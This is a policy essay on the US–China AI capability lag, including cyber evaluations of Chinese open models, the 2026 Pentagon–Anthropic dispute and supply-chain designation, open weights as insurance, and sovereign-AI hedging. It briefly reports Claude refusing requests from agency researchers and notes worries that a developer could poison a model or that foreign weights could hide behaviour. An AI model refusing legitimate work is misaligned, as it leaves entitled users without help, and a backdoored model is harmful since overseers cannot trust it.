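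Z.ai's GLM-5.2 did about as well on the short tasks as Opus 4.6, which was four months older, but on the network tests it only matched Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. DeepSeek V4 Pro was five months behind on the short tasks. On the main network test it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been among the best models at hacking even when it was new. V4 Pro was therefore more than seven months behind on that test, though AISI had fewer networks than short tasks and treats the network results as weaker evidence. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) also found GLM-5.2 level with Opus 4.6 on hacking, but put it six months behind overall.

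Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July. Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026) reported that K3 had "all but erased" the American lead and had beaten Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 in tests of building web pages. A week later, UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) described a large gap. K3 completed an average of 17 steps of a 32-step network attack, while the best American models completed 28.5. The assessment also tested whether models could turn 41 known browser flaws into working attacks. K3 never achieved the most serious kind, which lets an attacker run any code on the target, while the best American models achieved it 20 times on average.

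K3 completed the whole network attack once in ten attempts. If attempts are independent and each has a 10 percent chance of success, an attacker who made ten attempts would have about a 65 percent chance of succeeding at least once. The simulated network had no defenders, and real defenders might notice the failed attempts. Still, a model that usually fails can be dangerous if attackers can keep trying.

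### Newer figures

In October 2026 Bloomberg Intelligence put the best Chinese models 3 percent behind their American rivals, compared with 15 percent earlier in the year. It based this on LiveBench, a set of questions and puzzles on which DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash scored 81.1 and Anthropic's best model scored 83.4, according to The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026).

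Later that month Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, rebuilt its main index so that 60 percent of the weight came from private questions or hidden answers. ITHome's *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线* reports that V4.1 Flash scored 32 on the new index and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58. The headline gap between open and closed models grew from 3 points to 12. The 12-point gap counted Kimi K3.1 Pro as open, although Moonshot had not yet published all its weights. The best model whose weights were already out was 26 points behind.

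By December K3.1 Pro was available to download. Raschka scored models of different ages on one fixed index and found that K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published it and 93 days behind on 3 December. The lag grows by a day every day until somebody releases a better open model, so estimates made just after a release show the smallest lag. Amazon's Ergo, another open model, was 177 days behind on 3 December.

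The delay also varies by skill. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that open models were about seven months behind on a test of reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gives about the same delay in hacking for GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2. This may mean the narrowing AISI saw has stopped, but Barry and AISI used different tests. Ahmed reported in November that Chinese models' delay could grow to nine months as chips became harder to get and American companies got better at blocking distillation.

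Most of these estimates fall between three and eight months. Those that rely on private tests tend to be longer and are probably more accurate.

### Secret models and unequal computing power

All these figures describe models that outsiders can test. Closed developers sometimes hold back their strongest models, so the American lead may be larger than any published estimate. An unreleased model helps the American government only if the developer shares it.

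Chinese developers can also keep models closed, as Alibaba already does with some of its Qwen models. A Chinese military laboratory would have no reason to announce what it had built. A comparison of open and closed models would miss both, so the American lead over China could be shorter than the lead of closed models over open ones.

The estimates also measure only past gaps between open and closed models. AISI warned that its result didn't predict how soon open models would match Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, two closed models that had made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability AISI had measured.

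A country that has a model also needs enough chips to run it on a large scale. *China's AI runs on American chips*, published by the careers advice non-profit 80,000 Hours, estimates that the United States has roughly 16 times China's AI computing power. If both countries had the same model and gave it the same share of their chips, the United States could run about 16 times as many copies. That advantage comes from having more computing power, so the United States would keep it even if the model's weights were published.

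The same problem is worse for small groups. Tom's Hardware reports that one recommended setup for Kimi K3 needs at least 64 AI chips. The best open model that fits on a single chip scored 23 points below the top model on the index Artificial Analysis used in September. A criminal who can afford only one chip is much further behind than the headline figures suggest, unless he rents more. But open models can also be very cheap for what they do. AISI estimated that one long attempt on a simulated network cost $85 with Opus 4.6 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro.

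### What a few months are worth

METR, a research group, measures how long a task a model can complete half the time, counted in the hours a skilled person would need. If that length doubles every D months, a lead of L months gives

ratio of task lengths = 2^(L/D)

With task length doubling every 4.7 months, a four-month lead means the leader's best model can do tasks about 1.8 times as long as the follower's can, and a seven-month lead means about 2.8 times as long. If the follower's best model can do ten-hour tasks, the leader's can do tasks of 18 to 28 hours. The same lead produces a larger gap when progress is faster. If task length doubled every three months, a seven-month lead would mean tasks about five times as long.

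The formula holds only if open and closed models improve at the same rate. Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, fitted METR's data and found open models 4.4 months behind but improving faster, with a doubling time of 3.9 months against 5.5 for closed models. If those rates continued, open models would catch up in about a year. However, Mozilla campaigns for open models, and the private tests in October gave less reason to expect them to catch up.

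A ratio of 2.8 doesn't mean 2.8 times as much military or economic power. An army with better software still needs missiles and trained crews, and a company whose work consists of two-hour tasks gains little from a model that can do 28-hour ones. Even within hacking, the ratio depends on what you measure. The best American models got 1.7 times as far as Kimi K3 through the simulated network. On the browser test they averaged 76.2 percent, according to The Decoder, which is 2.4 times K3's score. In the most serious kind of attack, they led K3 by 20 to 0.

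The value of a lead also depends on how people use it. AISI urges defenders to use it as a head start, but this works only if they finish their repairs before the lead ends.

Anthropic's Amodei wants to use the lead to make AI safer. He argues that democracies can slow development to do this, but only by as much as they are ahead of China. Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough to slow down, and nobody gave a clear answer. If officials always want a longer lead first, they will never use it to make AI safer.

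### Whether automated research could make a short lead decisive

A few months might matter far more if AI systems did most AI research, as in Gertz and Kilcrease's scenario of a monopoly.

Suppose a developer is six months ahead when its models become good enough to double the speed of its research. In the six months before its rival reaches that point, the developer does a year's work at the old pace. If task length doubles with every 4.7 months of work at the old pace, the same rate as before, the developer's advantage in task length grows from a factor of 2.4 to a factor of 5.9.

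But then the rival's research doubles in speed too. It can now do that year's work in six months, so the ratio stops growing. Automation has made the lead more valuable, but the lead is still only six months.

The reply is weaker if the speed-up is very large. At ten times the old pace, the leader would do five years' work in six months, and the formula gives a ratio of about 7,000. That figure is probably much too high, because it assumes that discoveries never get harder and that experiments never wait for chips. But even a small fraction of that advantage might let a state break into its rival's military networks, or protect its own, before the rival could respond.

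The rival also may not get the same speed-up, because automated researchers need chips to run on and more chips for their experiments. If China had a sixteenth of America's computing power, its research might speed up much less, and it would then fall further behind in months as well as in ability. China would also have a stronger reason to steal the weights, since one successful theft could save it years of work.

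So far the measured lead hasn't grown rapidly. By Anthropic's own figures, Claude was leading about a quarter of the company's AI research by August 2026, yet in December Raschka still found the best open model only about three months behind. This is weak evidence about full automation, because people still supervised Claude's work and other developers had AI tools too.

A lead in AI research would also take time to turn into power. Factories and weapons take years to build, and running more AI researchers in a data centre can't remove all of that delay. Software attacks could come much sooner, so they are the most likely way for a short lead to become decisive.

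If a developer did reach that point, it would have good reason not to sell the model doing its research, because a rival could distil any model it sold. Published tests would then still show a gap of a few months, even as the real gap grew.

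## When a developer can refuse the government

If an American company has the best model, the American government can use it only on terms the company accepts. In February 2026 the Department of Defense demanded the right to use Anthropic's Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to allow two uses. The department then tried to stop every defence contractor from doing business with Anthropic.

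### What each side controls

A state that uses a closed model depends on the developer, which can refuse to sell, limit what customers may do with the model, train it to refuse certain requests, and withhold the next version. If the state uses an ordinary API, the developer can also cut off its access immediately.

Anthropic had little ability to interrupt the Pentagon's use of Claude. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a version for national security work that ran on other companies' platforms. Anthropic could not see the Pentagon's requests, alter the model or shut it off. Cloud companies and the Pentagon tested each new version before anyone used it in operations.

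Anthropic's terms were therefore only a promise in a contract. If an officer had broken them, Anthropic would probably never have known. It had more power over future use, because a deployed Claude doesn't improve and can only be updated by replacing it with a newly trained model. If the length of tasks that frontier models can do doubles every 4.7 months, a military that kept the same frontier model for a year would have one that could only do tasks about a sixth as long as the newest models could.

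The Pentagon's own purchases gave it little power over Anthropic. In July 2025 it agreed to pay up to $200 million over two years. That is at most $100 million a year, or about 0.15 percent of the $65 billion in annualised revenue that Anthropic had reportedly reached by July 2026. But many companies that sell to the Pentagon also buy from Anthropic, and the Pentagon could threaten far more of Anthropic's revenue by making them choose between the two. Anthropic told the court that the full restrictions could cost it several billion dollars in 2026.

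### The two uses in dispute

The dispute began in autumn 2025, when Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon wanted to replace Anthropic's restrictions with permission for "all lawful uses". In January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put a similar clause in every contract for AI services.

Anthropic's military terms already allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations. The company agreed to drop most of the remaining limits but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. It thought Claude was not yet reliable enough to run lethal weapons by itself. Its objection to surveillance was more about the law, which predates the new kinds of surveillance AI makes possible. For example, an agency that may lawfully read public posts one at a time could use a model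 to compile a file on everyone who writes them.

The Pentagon also had a practical complaint. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for it, said Anthropic's leaders had told him in December that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception. If so, it was a bad proposal, because a commander under attack can't wait for a company's approval. Michael also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in a military operation. But he did not identify any attempt to stop it, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Pentagon that the company had no objection.

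### The ultimatum

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities". He called Anthropic's concerns understandable but said other vendors had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label the government normally reserves for firms tied to foreign adversaries, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions.

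These threats contradicted each other, as Judge Rita Lin later pointed out in her order. One treated Anthropic as a danger to national security and the other as essential.

Amodei replied publicly on 26 February that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree. He accepted that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, and he had repeatedly offered to help it switch suppliers.

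The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave the Pentagon and some others six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced that no company that did business with the military could deal commercially with Anthropic. Taken literally, this meant that a firm that sold boots to the Army could not use Claude for its accounts. The government later conceded that no statute supported such a broad ban.

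The formal designation was narrower, barring Anthropic from supplying the Pentagon's national security systems directly or through a contractor. The stated reasons came from a four-page memo by Michael, who warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a war and complained of the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". On 4 March, the day Anthropic received the letter, Michael emailed Amodei about a draft contract and said the two sides were "very close here".

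### Two laws, two courts

The Pentagon had used two laws, as Anthropic (2026) explained in an appeal brief, so the company had to sue in two courts.

Anthropic won in California, where Judge Lin blocked the government's actions in March and ruled on 27 August that they were unlawful. The law at issue covers the risk that an adversary will sabotage a military system, and she found that a company arguing openly about a contract doesn't fit that description. She also found that the Pentagon had failed to consider milder measures, had given Anthropic no chance to respond beforehand, and had punished it for speaking publicly. By then the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could interfere with Claude during an operation. It argued instead that Anthropic might poison a future version, but conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

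Anthropic lost in Washington, where the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the designation by two votes to one on 25 September. The second law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, covers manipulation by "any person", not only an adversary. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), a law firm's analysis, the majority required only a reasonable security concern. The dissenting judge thought this law, too, required malicious intent.

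The majority cited Claude's refusal to answer researchers at one agency. Judge Lin's order makes this look less serious, because the agency appears to be the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which had been using the ordinary commercial Claude, and Anthropic had worked to fix the problem. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* reports a stronger argument from the majority, which concluded that Claude's training could constrain military operations even if Anthropic never touched the model again. The Pentagon couldn't rule this out by testing for refusals, because it can't test every order that might come up in a war.

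The courts also disagreed about free speech. The appeals court found no causal link between Anthropic's public statements and the designation, which it attributed to the failed negotiations. That finding is hard to reconcile with Michael's memo, which lists the company's conduct in the press among its reasons.

Judge Lin's injunction still blocks the broad bans, but the Pentagon can exclude Anthropic's products from its contracts under the second law. Contractors have to remove the products only if a contracting officer tells them to in writing. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), whether this applies to administrative work, such as the boot maker's accounts, will depend on the case.

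Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case on 13 October, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). By 20 November the court had not decided. Morse thought the court would probably agree to rehear the case, since it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

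### The government still wanted the models

The Pentagon kept using Claude to support operations in the Iran war after the talks collapsed, according to a CNBC report cited in Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). In April, White House officials met Amodei to discuss working together on Mythos, and news reports said the National Security Agency and NASA had begun deploying it. By June, the Commerce Department considered Anthropic's models valuable enough to keep from foreigners.

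Michael told CNBC on 20 November that Anthropic was still a supply-chain risk and that the Pentagon was not using Claude for "war activities". He complained that the company's terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development. Those categories are much broader than the two bans in the court record, and he did not explain the difference.

The Treasury removed Claude within about a week, but the Pentagon gave its own offices 180 days. An office can replace a chatbot quickly, but a system that engineers have built and tested around one model is harder to change. This is vendor lock-in, where a customer stays with a supplier because switching is difficult or expensive. Trade groups told the California court that contractors would have to re-engineer products they sold to the government.

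The designation has not ruined Anthropic. It went public on 19 November and raised $81.3 billion, the most any company had raised in a stock market listing, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*. But the California injunction had blocked the harshest measures since March, so investors never saw their full effect.

### What pressure can achieve

| Means | What it could achieve | Where it fails |
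|---|---|---|
| **Government** | | |
| Buying elsewhere | A model without the disputed terms | Other models may be worse, or their developers may refuse too |
| Supply-chain designation | Threatens a developer's sales to contractors | The military loses the model as well, and courts may intervene |
| Emergency production law | Puts military orders ahead of other customers' | May not override the developer's terms or make it retrain a model |
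| Ownership | Control of the weights and of future training | Very expensive, and engineers can leave |
| **Developer** | | |
| Refusing to sell | Denies the state new models | A rival may sell instead |
| Contract terms | Grounds to object or end the contract | The developer can't see secret violations |
| Limits built in by training | The model itself refuses | They can block legitimate work, and the customer can reject the model after testing |
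| Withdrawal | Ends API service at once | Can't reach a model on systems the developer doesn't control |

Anthropic's refusal was weak mainly because OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break. OpenAI and the Pentagon said the deal had a "safety layer", which Amodei dismissed as "safety theater" in a leaked memo to his staff. Either way, the Pentagon could get a frontier model without accepting Anthropic's terms.

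The Defense Production Act, a Korean War law, lets a president require companies to accept defence orders and fill them first. The law would help the Pentagon if Anthropic were short of computing power and serving banks before the Army, but the Pentagon already had Claude and wanted different terms. Commerce Department rules let a supplier reject a priority order if the buyer won't meet its regular terms of sale. Anthropic could have argued that its two bans were such terms, and the government could have replied that a company can't use its own terms of sale to avoid an emergency law. No court had to decide, because Hegseth never carried out his threat to use the Act.

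Nationalising a developer would be harder still. When President Truman seized steel mills in 1952 to prevent a strike during the Korean War, the Supreme Court ruled that he lacked the authority. Congress could authorise a purchase, but half of Anthropic would cost at least $635 billion, based on reports after its first day of trading that valued it at between about $1.27 trillion and nearly $2 trillion. A small stake would cost less but give little control. The government took about a tenth of the chipmaker Intel in 2025 without getting a seat on its board. Full ownership would also carry many of the dangers of a single national project, because it would put the model and the army under the same president.

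### Should a company be able to say no?

Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations. In April, the acting attorney general, Todd Blanche, said that operational control belonged to the president and the Pentagon, "not a tech company" (CGTN, 2026). Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, made the argument more carefully for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank founded by former Trump officials. He accepted that a company may criticise the government and refuse to do business with it, but thought Judge Lin had given too little weight to the uncertainty a commander faces when a critical supplier reserves control over lawful uses.

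Voters can remove a president but not Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and the next executive to refuse the government may have worse reasons. For example, a company with large sales in China might decline to help defend Taiwan and call that a matter of conscience too.

On the other hand, if AI replaces the soldiers and officials who could refuse to help an abusive government, a developer's refusal could preserve part of the check they provided. "Lawful" is also a weak limit if the government's own lawyers decide in secret what it means and no court hears about it until much later.

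Seventeen former national security officials, including Avril Haines, Jake Sullivan and Susan Rice, took Anthropic's side in October. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* says they warned that future administrations could punish any company that fell out of favour, and that developers would be afraid to adopt safeguards the Pentagon disliked. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer asks whether a logistics company that won't send its employees into a war zone without protection would now be a supply-chain risk too.

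The timing of a refusal matters. If a company disables a system during a battle, soldiers could die, and the government is right not to tolerate that possibility. Refusing openly before a contract begins gives the military time to find another supplier. Anthropic refused in advance and, on the evidence before Judge Lin, could not have disabled Claude during a battle. Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reports that the company's lawyer told the appeals court in May that the Pentagon could choose not to buy Claude. That choice would have kept the Pentagon in control of operations without making an example of the company.

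The developer's refusal would not have protected anyone from mass surveillance if another developer was willing to help. One company's refusal can draw attention to a dangerous use and delay it, but only Congress and the courts can forbid that use for every supplier.

### Open weights as insurance

The Pentagon's worry about black boxes applies to every closed supplier, so replacing Anthropic with OpenAI mostly changes which company can refuse next time. Open weights solve more of the problem, because no developer can withdraw the Pentagon's copy and military engineers can retrain the model if it refuses a lawful request.

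Dahlgren had made the industrial case for this in 2024. American forces already depend on open software, since Army smartphones and Navy warships run systems derived from Linux. A military model also needs retraining as conditions change. If its weights are available, several contractors can compete for that work, but only the developer or someone it authorises can retrain a closed model. Dahlgren added that the mere existence of good open models would strengthen the Pentagon's bargaining position with closed developers. He also worried about consolidation, which left the Pentagon with few aircraft and ship builders after the 1990s.

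Armed forces have already experimented with open models. Meta's licence forbade military use of its Llama models until November 2024, when Meta opened them to American defence agencies and contractors. Scale AI adapted one of them as Defense Llama. In a paper published earlier in 2024, researchers linked to the Chinese military described ChatBIT, an intelligence tool they had built on Llama despite the ban, which Meta had no practical way to enforce against them.

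Whether an open model is worth keeping as a backup depends on how likely a closed supplier is to refuse and how much the backup would help. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the supplier has a 10 percent chance of withdrawing each year and that losing it would cost the Pentagon $1 billion. An open model that could prevent 70 percent of that loss would save $70 million a year on average, so it would be worth keeping ready for $40 million a year.

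A second closed model might prevent even more of the loss at a lower price, but only if its developer doesn't refuse for the same reasons as the first. Open weights are therefore most valuable for uses that several developers might reject, and for systems that have to keep working for years without any developer's help.

They also have disadvantages. The Pentagon would give up several months of progress, and perhaps more in difficult hacking, where a military would particularly want the best model. It would have to pay for chips and employ people to test and maintain the model. If it hired one contractor for all of this, it could end up locked in to the contractor instead of the developer.

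An open model also becomes outdated, as Claude Gov does. The Pentagon can adapt the copy it has, but it depends on developers to publish better ones, and Meta now keeps its most advanced model closed. Many of the strongest open alternatives are Chinese. American officers would be reluctant to use them in weapons or intelligence systems, because even careful inspection of the weights can't rule out hidden behaviour.

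The Pentagon's sensible choice is probably to buy the best closed models from more than one company and keep an open model ready for work that can't be interrupted. That would make the military safer, but it would also weaken the check that Anthropic tried to provide. An agency that retrained an open model for itself could carry out the surveillance Anthropic refused to support, and no developer could stop it by withholding the next version.

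## Leverage over other countries, and how they respond

The Pentagon and Anthropic could at least take their dispute over Claude to American courts and voters. A French ministry that buys an American model can lose it because of a dispute in Washington that has nothing to do with France. Anthropic's foreign customers lost access to its two best models in June 2026, when a Commerce Department directive led the company to switch them off.

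### How dependence becomes leverage

*Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) divides countries into producer states, in practice the United States and China, and dependent states, which are all other countries, dependent to varying degrees. The two producer states control about 90 percent of the computing power for frontier AI, and their companies built all 50 of the top-ranked models.

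Political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman studied the networks that carry bank messages and internet traffic, and found that a state at the centre of a network can cut others off or watch what passes through. Woodward and Rogoyski apply this finding to AI, where a few companies and their cloud partners are at the centre.

A producer state can also ask for something in return for access. The United Arab Emirates accepted American export conditions and limits on its cooperation with China in exchange for a framework for a five-gigawatt AI campus with American chips. This leverage worked well for the United States, which got what it wanted without cutting off anyone's access.

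Cutting off another country's access to an AI model can weaken later threats to do so again, because users have more reason to prepare backups. Imagine a foreign bank that would lose $100 million if it suddenly lost access to its American model. For $3 million a year, it could keep a second model ready, which would prevent $80 million of that loss. If the bank puts the chance of a cutoff at 1 percent a year, the backup saves it an average of $800,000 a year and isn't worth buying. After experiencing a cutoff, the bank might raise its estimate to 10 percent. The backup would then save an average of $8 million a year, so the bank would buy it. Another cutoff would cost the bank only $20 million, so threatening one wouldn't win many concessions.

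Satellite navigation roughly followed this pattern. The United States deliberately degraded the civilian GPS signal until 2000 and afterwards kept the ability to deny it in a crisis. Europe built Galileo despite decades of alliance with Washington, while China built BeiDou and Russia revived GLONASS. Together the three systems cost tens of billions of dollars. Woodward and Rogoyski think American promises about AI will be even harder to believe, because private companies own the models and also answer to shareholders and creditors.

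The June directive was a particularly poor use of leverage because it damaged the United States' reputation as a supplier and won no concession from other countries. Washington wanted Anthropic to fix a jailbreak and wasn't asking other countries for anything. Foreign customers still lost access, and the French president warned that European governments could not build on models that somebody might switch off overnight.

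A cutoff also leaves a dependent state's enemies with much of the AI access they had before. Criminals can download open models and remove their safeguards, and spies can open ordinary accounts with closed developers under false names. A country that loses access may therefore have to defend its hospitals with weaker models while attackers keep using stronger ones.

The June cutoff may turn out to have been an exception. Anthropic restored Fable 5 within three weeks, and American developers earn a growing share of their revenue abroad, which gives them a strong reason to resist another cutoff. Woodward and Rogoyski, whose draft paper was published without peer review, admit that they generalise from a single case, but they argue that governments tend to reuse a tool once they have seen it work. The American review process for new models, which also began in June, makes reuse more likely.

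### Did customers leave?

The most often cited figure comes from the routing service OpenRouter, where the combined share of Google, Anthropic and OpenAI fell from 55 percent in January to 33 percent in June, according to Dawn. Dawn's report linked growing interest in open models to the access restrictions.

The timing doesn't fit very well. Anthropic received the directive on 12 June, about nine-tenths of the way through the first half of the year. Fable 5 had been on sale for three days, so few customers could have moved much of their work to it. Anthropic's older models stayed available, as did nearly everything from Google and OpenAI.

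Price better explains most of the fall. Closed models cost about six times as much as open ones in 2025, and Dawn noted that open models were already gaining users for that reason. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 13 June, the day after the directive. R Street Institute's *Model Panic* puts it within one percentage point of the leading American models at about a fifth of the cost, though government testers put it six months behind overall. A programmer who switched to GLM-5.2 that week could have done so to avoid depending on Washington, to save money, or both.

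OpenRouter's users can also switch models much faster than a bank could, so they are a poor guide to the rest of the market. And because OpenRouter measures usage in tokens, not revenue, a company that loses a share of usage there may lose a much smaller share of its revenue.

The two numbers from OpenRouter can't show whether the directive drove foreign customers away. A better test would compare foreign and American customers' use week by week, before and after 12 June. Both groups lost Fable 5, but foreigners had more reason to expect that it would happen again. If the directive drove them away, their use should have fallen further than American use and recovered less after Anthropic restored the model on 1 July.

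In October, more than three months after the American models came back, the Chinese models Kimi, DeepSeek and Qwen held the top three places on OpenRouter, according to The Insider's *Администрация Трампа собирается обязать компании США раскрывать использование китайских ИИ-моделей*, a summary of a Reuters report. Customers may have stayed away from the American models out of distrust, but the Chinese models were also still cheaper, so these later figures don't settle the question either.

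The directive seems to have changed how some customers think about their suppliers. Haitham Mengad, who runs a music startup, told Dawn that losing Fable 5 was a powerful moment for seeing open models as an alternative. Oren Michels, head of the software company Barndoor AI, said companies used to buy from Anthropic or OpenAI but "no one buys only one" now. Two founders are not much evidence, but they describe something close to the bank's reaction in the example, where customers keep the American model and add a backup.

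Governments had begun to hedge well before June. In February, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS 2026) attributed the growing interest in "sovereign AI", meaning national control over AI, largely to unease about American policy. Countries already feared that Washington would change its rules, restrict access or use their dependence against them, and the directive confirmed that fear.

### What a dependent state can buy

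A dependent state can protect itself in roughly five ways, which it can combine. The costs in the table are rough estimates from Woodward and Rogoyski, and the delay for open models is the range found in most recent tests.

| Choice | Cost | Capability | What others can still cut off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign closed model with guarantees | Normal prices, plus any concessions to the producer state | The frontier | The model, if the producer state breaks its promise |
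| Domestic hosting | Tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars for essential public services | Depends on the model | New chips, and new versions of a licensed model |
| Foreign open weights | Less than $10 million to adapt a model, plus hosting | About three to eight months behind | New versions, and copies on foreign computers |
| Domestic model | Hundreds of millions of dollars for a 2026 frontier model, and more for each later one | Usually well behind | Chips, and sometimes foreign investment |
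| Shared model | The cost of a domestic model, divided among members | Better than most members could build alone | Chips, and access if the other members object |

A contract with Anthropic would have done little to protect customers' access to Fable 5 in June, because Anthropic was obeying a legal order and only the American government could have promised continued access. The order applied to the model's supplier, so customers who bought Fable 5 through a large cloud company lost it as well.

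Woodward and Rogoyski advise dependent states to negotiate such promises, much as they do for energy and weapons. They suggest published criteria for restrictions, consultation beforehand, exemptions for allies and remedies when something goes wrong. But promises can end with the administration that made them. President Biden's January 2025 export rule gave 18 close allies preferential access to advanced chips and models, but the Trump administration dropped it before its main obligations took effect.

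### Hosting and chips

A state can get more protection by running models on computers inside its borders. When the Pentagon used Claude this way, through platforms that Anthropic didn't control, Anthropic could not shut it off. A foreign government that wanted to host a closed model would still need the developer's agreement, and probably the US government's, to receive the weights.

Malaysia would need chips to host its own models, and most of the best ones are American designs. A Commerce Department rule that came into force on 19 November requires licences for advanced chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Morrison Foerster, notes an exception for qualifying buyers with American headquarters. Malaysia may therefore find it easier to get a new data centre if an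 American company owns it, which would undermine the purpose of hosting its own models.

The rule also covers some chips already in place. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that if a foreign data centre starts selling large amounts of computing power to companies headquartered in China, its owner may need American permission. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security said it wanted to stop Chinese companies from getting around chip controls by renting abroad (BIS, 2026). That aim is reasonable, but the rule gives Washington some control over who may use computers in other countries, such as Brazil.

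CNAS's Sovereign AI Index tracks government-backed projects outside the United States and China. About 70 percent of the projects had a foreign partner, and four-fifths of those partners were American. The index concluded that building a national data centre mostly shifts a country's dependence from American cloud companies to another part of the American supply chain.

Still, depending on American chips is safer than depending on an American API. Access to an API can end in an evening, but if the United States stops chip exports, the chips a country already owns keep working, which gives its government years to find others.

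### Building on someone else's weights

A country that has computers also needs models to run on them, and many governments adapt an open model from abroad. Of the 139 projects in the CNAS index, 50 involve language models, and 40 of those disclose how their developers built the models. *Open Weights and Sovereign AI*, a newsletter post by one of the index's authors, counts 19 built on existing open weights, 17 built from scratch and four that did both.

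Ukraine is building its national model on Gemma, Google's family of open-weight models. In a foreword to the Tony Blair Institute's *Open Source* (2026), Ukraine's acting digital minister, Oleksandr Bornyakov, wrote that sovereignty means "owning the adaptation layer, not paying for a black box". The institute, a London policy organisation, agrees, arguing that most of the value of AI will come from using it well in hospitals, factories and public offices, so a country that can't build frontier models can still benefit greatly from them.

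Other American allies have chosen Chinese models. Rakuten AI 3.0, Japan's largest model when it appeared in March 2026, received funding from the Japanese government's AI programme. People who examined its configuration files found that Rakuten had built it on DeepSeek V3. Homeland Security News Wire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft* lists another model funded by the Japanese government and Singapore's flagship Sea-Lion as built on Alibaba's Qwen.

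The Chinese government can't switch off Rakuten AI 3.0. But Rakuten can't make DeepSeek publish a successor, and China's proposed export licences might stop DeepSeek from doing so. The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, warns that careless use of Chinese open models replaces one dependency with another. The new dependency is milder, because a country that loses access to future versions can keep using its current one, which becomes outdated over months instead of failing at once. This matters a lot for services that only need to keep running.

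The Tony Blair Institute describes two further ways that an open model can tie a country to the model's maker. A ministry might choose DeepSeek and then buy the cloud service and chips that run it best. Huawei already sells DeepSeek as part of its cloud service in South Africa. Or companies might build so many products around one family of models that switching to another becomes expensive, even though the weights are free.

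A country that wants open weights as insurance needs its own copy of the files and enough chips to run them. Renting an open model from a company abroad is convenient, but another government could order that company to cut off service.

### National and shared models

Training a domestic model protects a country from the decisions of foreign developers, but it is expensive and the model ages quickly. Better training methods alone halve the computing needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. If a model costs C to train today, matching it t months later costs roughly

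cost = C × 2^(−t/8)

Matching a model that costs $1 billion to train today would cost about $350 million in a year and $125 million in two. So a determined country can build last year's model for much less than it originally cost. But the cost of training the newest models has multiplied by about 3.5 each year since 2020. If both trends continue, next year's frontier model will cost about ten times as much as a copy of this year's model built at the same time.

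Britain has world-class researchers and has committed £2 billion to expand public computing twentyfold by 2030. But its Isambard-AI supercomputer in Bristol, where British companies are training an open national model, draws about 5 megawatts, while one frontier training cluster draws 25 to 35 times as much.

Mistral, the French developer, is probably Europe's best answer to this problem. Dawn describes it as largely alone among Western companies in championing open models. The Commerce Department can't order it to cut off a French hospital with a letter like the one Anthropic received. But none of the 50 top-ranked models in the CNAS index is Mistral's, and Nvidia is one of its shareholders. Mistral gives France a developer under French law and engineers who know how to train a model, but not a frontier model.

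The Tony Blair Institute thinks most national models built from scratch waste public money because they soon fall behind. That seems right for general chatbots, but less convincing for models in languages that foreign developers neglect, or for a country that wants engineers who could take over development if foreign companies stopped publishing weights. India's Sarvam models, for example, are trained on Indian languages for use in health and education, and they have a purpose even if other models rank higher.

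Countries can share the cost. The European Union wants to raise €200 billion for AI, including four or five "gigafactories" with about 100,000 chips each. Together they would still have fewer chips than the 550,000 or so that SpaceX already has at Colossus 2. European industry also pays roughly twice as much for electricity as American industry. And members would have to agree whose work comes first when computing power runs short, which is hardest in the sort of crisis the project is meant for.

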